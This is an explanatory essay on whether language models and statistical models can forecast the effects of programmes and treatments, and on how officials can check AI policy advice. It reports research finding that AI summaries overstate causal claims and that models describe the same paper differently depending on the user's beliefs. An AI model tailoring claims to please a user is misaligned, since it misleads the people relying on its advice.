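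Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model, in a second prompt, that the price had been drawn at random and that the customer did not know this. Across several generations of GPT models, up to GPT-4.1 and some reasoning models, this reduced errors by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the predicted chance of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large to be useful. Training the model on survey answers for other products, with the random prices explained, reduced it to 11 points.

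The second prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers, so the gain may not come entirely from the information about randomisation. Either way, the finding may help explain why Vivalt's forecasts did well. The plans in that study usually stated how the researchers would assign the treatment, and the models forecast the difference between groups directly instead of acting out each participant.

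### Digital twins built from tax records

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) uses "twin" differently, to mean a prediction of what a person would have earned without a training programme. The prediction comes from a statistical model of tax records, not a language model. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial, so a reliable substitute for trials would be valuable.

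The team had records of 105,216 people who took part in training programmes, and tax data on 327 million adults between 1999 and 2025. Using data on people who did not take part, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict later earnings from work history, industry, neighbourhood and other facts. They then applied it to participants and compared the predictions with their actual earnings. A second model estimated how likely each person was to enrol, which helped correct for differences between participants and non-participants.

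Suppose a participant earns $34,000 and their predicted earnings without training are $30,000. The estimated effect is $4,000. But if people who sign up are more motivated and would have earned $31,000 anyway, the true effect is $3,000. Tax records do not include motivation, and Chetty and colleagues accept that such confounding may remain. They therefore measured how far their estimates fell from the results of 37 randomised trials, and used the spread of those gaps to judge how uncertain an estimate is for a programme that has not had a trial.

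The estimates closely matched the trial results, with typical errors similar in size to those of the trials. Errors were 60% smaller than with the older statistical methods, a reduction the researchers attribute to much larger samples and more detailed records. A famous 1986 study that convinced many economists not to trust observational estimates of training programmes drew its comparison group from a survey of about 16,000 people.

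A treatment effect is the difference between outcomes with and without a programme. Accurate forecasting can supply the outcome without the programme, if the forecaster has good data and trials to check against. The outcome with the programme came from people who had already taken the training, so the method evaluates existing programmes and could not have predicted the effect of a new one. It also assumes that people choose to enrol in untested programmes for much the same reasons as in the 37 tested ones. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which gives him a stake in their success.

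### Why text is different from hospital records

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem rules out inferring the effects of actions from observational data alone. Vivalt's results do not contradict it, because a language model's training data also include reports of experiments, explanations of how things work, and the everyday knowledge that people gain by acting and seeing what happens.

In the example of the operation, one sentence in a medical journal reporting the results of a trial would settle whether the operation works, does nothing or does harm, which no number of hospital records could do.

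*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by analysing measurements from many mountains, with suitable assumptions, or by reading it in an encyclopaedia. To describe the second route, the paper defines a "meta" causal model, whose observational data contain answers to interventional questions about another model. The encyclopaedia is an example, because a reader can learn from it what an intervention on altitude would do without intervening on the encyclopaedia itself.

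The theorem still applies where the text has no such answers. If people have written only about a correlation, a model trained on every article about it is in the same position as the hospital forecaster. Using the loophole also requires assuming that the text is mostly right about causes, which a reader cannot verify from the text alone.

### Causal parrots and unfamiliar problems

Zečević and colleagues conjectured that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the answer appeared in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot", able to repeat causal facts but not to work out new ones. They acknowledged that they could not prove this, because they would have to trace each answer to its source in the training text.

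Their evidence came from models that are now old. They asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, while always saying yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, though the researchers suspected that its training data had included an earlier version of their paper. They also tested chains of causes that mixed real names with invented ones such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 got 13 of 15 right, and all 15 after seeing a few worked examples.

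Vivalt's results do not fit the strict version of the conjecture, because nobody had published the effects and so the models could not have reproduced them from their training data. A weaker version could still be true. A model's training data may include reports of hundreds of reminder schemes and tutoring programmes, and the model may forecast the effect of a new one by comparing it with the most similar of these. Such comparisons would be enough to do well on most of the questions, and would be useful to someone planning another tutoring programme. They would help much less with a policy unlike anything in the literature, for which a model would have to reason from mechanisms.

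Tests of causal reasoning use problems that a model cannot solve from memory. Suppose a model reads a story about a planet where opening umbrellas makes it rain, and is asked what would happen if everyone kept them closed. A model that relies on the familiar link between umbrellas and rain will say that the rain would continue. *METER* (2026) asked models questions about passages, covering all three of Pearl's layers, and removed questions that models could answer without reading the passage. Irrelevant details often distracted the models when they had to find causes, and their answers about interventions and counterfactuals often departed from the passage.

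*Caliper* (2026) used three existing sets of questions to test whether publicly released models respond to the causal structure of a problem or to cues in its wording. It presents its findings as a weakness in the usual way of testing, which asks a question once with no examples, and does not claim that they show the limit of what such models could do with training or better prompts. These two studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026. But their results agree with the tests on simulated organisms, where language models had trouble reasoning from a supposed mechanism. The evidence that language models have causal knowledge of familiar programmes is therefore better than the evidence that they can reason causally about new ones.

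### Errors inherited from the literature

A model that learns about causes from text will also learn the mistakes in it. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used language models to analyse almost 200,000 articles and study how often social scientists use causal language for findings that do not support it (Annenberg School for Communication, *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, October 2026). They found causal language in 46% of the cross-sectional studies they reviewed. Such studies measure people at one point in time and usually cannot separate cause from correlation. The problem has grown substantially over the past two decades.

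In an experiment with 1,105 people, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), readers frequently took such abstracts as evidence of causation, but less often when the abstract included the type of study or described only an association.

The team then had five language models summarise the articles. The summaries could worsen the overstatement by dropping cautious phrases or by adding causal claims where the article described only an association. Asking the models to be careful reduced this, and some prompts produced summaries with fewer overstatements than the original abstracts. According to *Narrative License*, the group's project page at the University of Pennsylvania, models can also describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes and beliefs. Someone who already favours a policy may therefore get a stronger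 causal claim than someone who doubts it.

This work concerns summaries, so it does not show how much overstated claims distort a model's forecasts of trials. The distortion is probably smallest where many trials exist, because their results correct the overstated claims in the training text, and it could be severe where there are few or none. Before 2002, for example, much of the medical literature associated hormone therapy with less heart disease, and a model trained on it would probably have forecast a benefit in the trial that found harm.

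### What the trials leave out

That kind of failure would barely show in Vivalt's scores, because few of the reported effects were harmful. Suppose 95 out of 100 programmes improve an outcome by 0.10 SD and five worsen it by 0.20. A forecaster who always says +0.10 has a median error of zero and a mean squared error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0115 for always guessing zero. This forecaster would score well but would recommend all five harmful programmes. To test whether models can predict harm, researchers would need a sample with many harmful treatments, preferably ones that experts expected to work.

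Most of the effects were also modest. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of 0.0400 on the newest papers, so the typical effect was about 0.20 SD. There is some evidence that the models can predict larger effects. The published averages imply a typical effect of nearly 0.6 SD in the four papers released in January. Guessing zero for those four would have given a squared error of about 0.34, compared with about 0.03 for GPT-5.5. One of the four papers tested supervised maths practice with Khan Academy, an online learning service, in Indian schools. But four is a very small sample, and a large effect may be easy to predict when the outcome is close to what the programme teaches.

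The questions are a selected group. The models drew 14,103 from the plans, but about nine-tenths did not make it into the main sample, mostly because the papers did not report a clearly matching result. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to forecast better when the plan was longer. A manager who describes an idea to a chatbot in two sentences may get a less accurate forecast.

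Trials also cover only programmes that somebody thought worth testing, could afford and could ethically assign at random. Nobody has randomised whole countries to a new pension system or a ban on a major industry. A trial with a few thousand people usually doesn't change wages, prices or other people's expectations, but a national policy can change all three. A model could forecast the effect of a job training course on 500 people almost exactly and still be wrong about its effect on five million, who would compete for the same jobs.

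## How to obtain and check intervention advice from an AI system

Many decisions concern actions that nobody has tested in a trial. Researchers have developed methods that target P(Y | do(X)) directly. Some predict a person's risk under each available action, some check whether different causal models lead to the same conclusion about an action, and some test a decision rule on the people it affects. Someone consulting a general AI system can rarely apply these methods themselves, but they can ask questions that serve the same purpose.

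### Predicting risk under each treatment

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs estimates of the patient's risk with and without it. Statisticians call these predictions under interventions. Van Geloven and colleagues explain why the usual ways of building a risk model don't produce them. Some developers enter current treatment as one more predictor, which caused the misleading figures for blood pressure pills in PREDICT. Others use data only from patients who had the treatment. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, was built entirely on data from patients who had surgery, so it can't be used to estimate how they would have fared without it.

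A model can also mislead doctors if its developers ignore treatment. British GPs use QRISK3, a model of heart attack and stroke risk, to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins. Its developers ignored that some people in the data started statins after their risk factors were recorded. A patient can therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is now thinking of withholding.

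*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several models of cardiovascular disease using the records of four million UK patients. It illustrates the models with an invented patient, Jane, who is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140 mmHg. The table gives her ten-year risk.

| Model | Without blood pressure drugs | With blood pressure drugs |
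|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictive model | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| Drug effect fixed in advance, first visit | 17.3% | 12.8% |
| Drug effect fixed in advance, three months later | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Two-component model | 16.9% | 10.7% if her pressure falls to 120, 13.5% if it falls to 130 |

In the ordinary model, as in PREDICT, the drugs appear to raise the risk. Sperrin and colleagues note that this wrong sign is common.

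A simple remedy is to replace the drugs' coefficient with the effect reported in published reviews, then fit the rest of the model around it. This gives sensible figures at Jane's first visit, but after the drugs lower her blood pressure, the model counts their benefit twice, through the coefficient and through the lower pressure. If she returns after three months on the drugs with a pressure of 120, her estimated risk on them drops from 12.8% to 11.1%, although the only change is the one the drugs were supposed to make.

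The two-component model avoids this by splitting the work. The baseline component is an ordinary predictive model, which estimates Jane's risk if she carries on as she is. The intervention component then adjusts that figure using causal estimates of what each risk factor does. Here, each extra mmHg of blood pressure multiplies the rate of cardiovascular disease by 1.025. Lowering it by 20 mmHg therefore multiplies the rate by 1/1.025²⁰, or about 0.61, and Jane's risk becomes

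1 − (1 − 0.169)^0.61 ≈ 0.107

At later visits, the model keeps Jane's original blood pressure in the baseline component and applies only the change since then, so it counts the benefit once. It can also handle several actions together. For example, bringing her blood pressure, weight and cholesterol to healthy levels would lower her risk to 6.2%.

The ordinary model and the two-component model were about equally accurate, with average calibration errors of about 0.1 percentage points and discrimination scores of 0.869 and 0.871. Nobody could tell from these figures that one of the models gives the wrong answer about blood pressure drugs.

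The method works only if its causal estimates are correct and apply to the patients in question, and if the diagram of how the risk factors affect one another leaves out nothing important. The model also assumes that a given fall in blood pressure brings the same benefit however the patient achieves it. A similar assumption would have failed for the heart rhythm drugs in CAST, which increased deaths. If a model had judged them only by how far they reduced extra heartbeats, it would have recommended them. Sperrin and colleagues allow for effects that bypass the listed risk factors, but modellers can include only the effects they know about.

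Checking the predictions is difficult too. In their main tests, the researchers used the causal effects built into the models to calculate how patients would have fared under other treatments. These tests check the baseline forecast but not the effects. The researchers also tried reweighting patients who stayed on one treatment, but a few patients received most of the weight, and the estimated treatment effects had the wrong sign, probably because of confounding. The case for the model's advice therefore rests mainly on the outside studies that supplied the effects.

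### Checking whether rival models agree

When nobody knows which causal model is right, it may be enough to know that all the plausible ones give the same answer about the action under consideration. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. List the causal models that fit the observational data.
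2. Find an intervention about which at least two of them disagree, and carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every model that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until the remaining models agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen size.

If the true model was on the original list, the remaining models must be right about all those interventions, including the ones nobody carried out. The researchers call this guarantee a certificate. The procedure can save many experiments because it doesn't have to single out the true model.

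The researchers tested the procedure on neural networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the answers based on shape in 26% of cases, the same rate as would be expected from a rule that used only colour. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify how a network would respond to the remaining edits.

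The three models of the operation show how this might work in a hospital, where chance also affects the results. Suppose surgeons operate on 20 patients picked at random. Model A predicts that about 18 will be well a year later, model B predicts 10 and model C 9. If at least 15 are well, the surgeons can discard B and C, and if fewer are well, they can discard A. If one of the three models is true, each conclusion has at most about a 2% chance of being wrong. The surgeons wouldn't need to choose between B and C, because the operation has no average benefit in either.

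But the true model may be missing from the list. Suppose 70% of patients would be well if everyone had the operation and 30% if nobody did, which also fits the hospital's records. About 14 of the 20 patients would then probably be well. The surgeons would probably discard A and conclude that the operation is useless, although it raises the recovery rate by 40 percentage points.

Khanzadeh and colleagues found the same weakness in their networks. Some certificates were worthless because the network bypassed an internal unit that every model on the list relied on, and the procedure did not reveal this. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the worthless certificates. Adding a few checks that no model on the list suggested is therefore a useful but incomplete safeguard.

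The size limit also matters for policy. Models that predict similar effects for a small tax change may predict different effects for a large one, as the history of the Phillips curve suggests.

If the models still disagree and no further experiment is possible, an adviser should report the range of their answers. For the operation, the three models give effects from −10 to +80 points, and the assumption-free bounds run from −10 to +90. Someone consulting a language model can ask it to give several explanations that fit the known facts and to say what each implies about the action. Agreement among the answers is only weak reassurance, because the list may be incomplete and language models had trouble working out such implications in the tests on simulated organisms.

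### Testing the decision rule

A decision rule specifies what to do for a given prediction, such as offering statins to everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Accurately predicting outcomes under each treatment doesn't show that a rule works, because doctors may ignore it or patients may refuse treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which hospitals use the model, then compares patients' outcomes. Randomising hospitals rather than individual patients prevents doctors from applying what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group.

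The drawback is that such trials need more patients, since people treated in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributes m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the number of patients must rise by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 patients in each hospital and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is about 3. A trial of 2,000 patients then provides about as much information as one that randomised 670 patients individually.

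Staggered introduction, as in the Welsh PRISMATIC trial, gives every site the tool eventually, which can make sites easier to recruit. The analysis has to separate the tool's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. A cheaper first step is to use an earlier trial of the treatment to estimate what the rule would have achieved, as Athey and colleagues did for student reminders. All these designs should measure the rule's cost and the outcome it is meant to improve, such as deaths or graduations, not just the model's accuracy.

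### AI systems as policy advisers

General AI systems give advice on far more questions than anyone could test in this way. In October 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, launched a website of economic analysis built largely with AI. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that if Furman ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff members and current AI systems, he "would somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Furman said people would still have to attend meetings and speak to Congress and the press. He also said AI systems, properly used, were already more reliable on facts than any human.

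Irwin (2026) reports in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* that several former officials disagreed. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, argued that its work depends on understanding what a president needs to know at a given moment. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, pointed out that Furman's junior staff had gone on to senior posts in government and research. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools at two federal offices that made research faster and better, and demand for research grew so much that the offices needed more economists.

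In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) regretted choosing such a provocative example but largely stood by the claim. He estimated that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did when he ran it. He expected those ten to talk often with outside economists, who would challenge their ideas.

This argument was mostly about jobs, but Sahm also questioned the quality of AI advice. According to a Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), she wrote in Bloomberg that the council's most important task is to stop bad ideas, and that people point these out while AI models tend not to. She recalled that the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked for the council in the 1960s, thought the most valuable thing he had ever done was a memo against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal.

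Sahm was drawing on experience rather than a test of AI systems, and a user can at least ask a system to argue against a plan. But Furman's point about factual reliability doesn't address hers. Women taking hormones did have less heart disease, and a fact-checker would have approved a memo that reported it. The mistake was concluding that the hormones caused the difference.

Many officials already consult AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 surveyed US federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI level with experts and web searches. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought governments used it effectively. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan,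 2026) reports that trust in AI averaged 4.5 out of 10 among 130 surveyed public sector staff in Scotland. Some governments restrict how officials use AI. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid them to generate answers with AI, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026).

These surveys measure use and opinion, so they can't show whether the resulting decisions were better. Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 government staff about Gennai, the government's own AI service. Weekly users were mostly satisfied, and the agency estimated that they saved an average of 1.83 hours a week (日本時事新聞, *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計*, 2026). Staff could be satisfied and save time even if the advice they got was wrong. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that only 10 of 36 member countries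 reported measuring the impact of any government use of AI, even in money saved.

### A worked consultation

Suppose a city wants to raise the earnings of unemployed residents and asks an AI system whether a training course for care assistants would help. The system replies that people who complete such courses earn $6,000 a year more than other unemployed people. The figures in this example are invented, but assume this one is accurate.

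The city should first specify the action it can take. It can offer people free places on a course, but it can't make them complete it. If 60% of those offered a place finish, and the course does nothing for the rest, a gain of $6,000 for each person who finishes averages $3,600 for each place offered.

The city also has to decide what to compare the offer with. If half of the $6,000 reflects the greater motivation of people who sign up, the gain is $3,000 for each person who finishes and $1,800 for each place. The city should ask for the same figures for other ways it might spend the money, such as subsidising wages.

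A better question for the AI system would describe an experiment: "If the city offered places by lottery to half of the applicants, how much more would that half earn two years later than the other half?" This question specifies the action, the comparison and the date, and the lottery rules out systematic differences in motivation between the two groups. The question also resembles the study plans that language models used to make good forecasts in Vivalt's study. The city should ask for a range as well as a single figure.

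Next, the city should ask what evidence the answer rests on. For each study, the system should state who took part, how they came to be on the course, and whether the result is from a trial, a natural experiment or a comparison of people who chose for themselves whether to take the course. Someone should then read the most important studies, because AI summaries can turn associations into causal claims. If there have been no trials of similar courses, the city should treat the estimate as much less certain, however precise it looks.

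People will also adapt to the programme. Employers may lower the wages they offer if many new care assistants are looking for work, and colleges may raise their fees once the city is paying. A trained applicant may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone who lost the lottery. Total earnings in the city would then be unchanged, but the lottery would show a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Offering the course in randomly chosen districts would reveal more of these effects, provided people mostly look for work close to home. The city can also ask the system to forecast how many care jobs will be open next year, since AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions like this well.

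Before it starts, the city should write down what result would prove the advice wrong. Suppose 4,000 people apply for 2,000 places and earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is

1.96 × 20,000 × √(2/2,000) ≈ $1,240

If people who were offered a place earned $1,800 more, the city could rule out both a zero effect and the $3,600 that the original answer implied. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about $3,900, and the same result would rule out neither. A small city would do better to share a trial with other cities or rely on trials from elsewhere.

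### The comparison with human advisers

Human advisers also confuse correlation with causation, so this flaw alone is not a fair reason to reject AI advice. People recommended hormones to prevent heart disease, suppressed extra heartbeats and moved pupils into algebra too early. Experts have a poor record at plain forecasting too. Harford recalls that the predictions Tetlock collected from political and economic specialists were barely better than chance. An official deciding whether to use an AI system should therefore compare it with whoever would otherwise give the advice.

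There is little evidence on how AI systems compare with human advisers. GPT-4 matched a group of human experts at forecasting the results of one large experiment, but Vivalt's study of newer models had no human forecasters. Human advisers may know things about a place or an institution that nobody has written down. They also differ from one another, so one may notice an error that the others miss, whereas a hundred cities that consult the same AI system may all receive the same wrong answer. This is a difference of degree, because human advisers can also share an error, as when thousands of doctors prescribed hormones on the basis of the same few studies.

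Harford adds that the process of forecasting can be as valuable as the forecast, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Officials who only ask an AI system for a number lose that benefit, though they could still write down their own estimate before seeing the system's.

Governments could make the comparison fairly cheaply. Before each trial, a department could ask its own economists, an AI system, and economists working with the system to estimate the programme's effect and recommend whether to adopt it. It could then score all three against the result. The trials should include some programmes that turn out to do harm.
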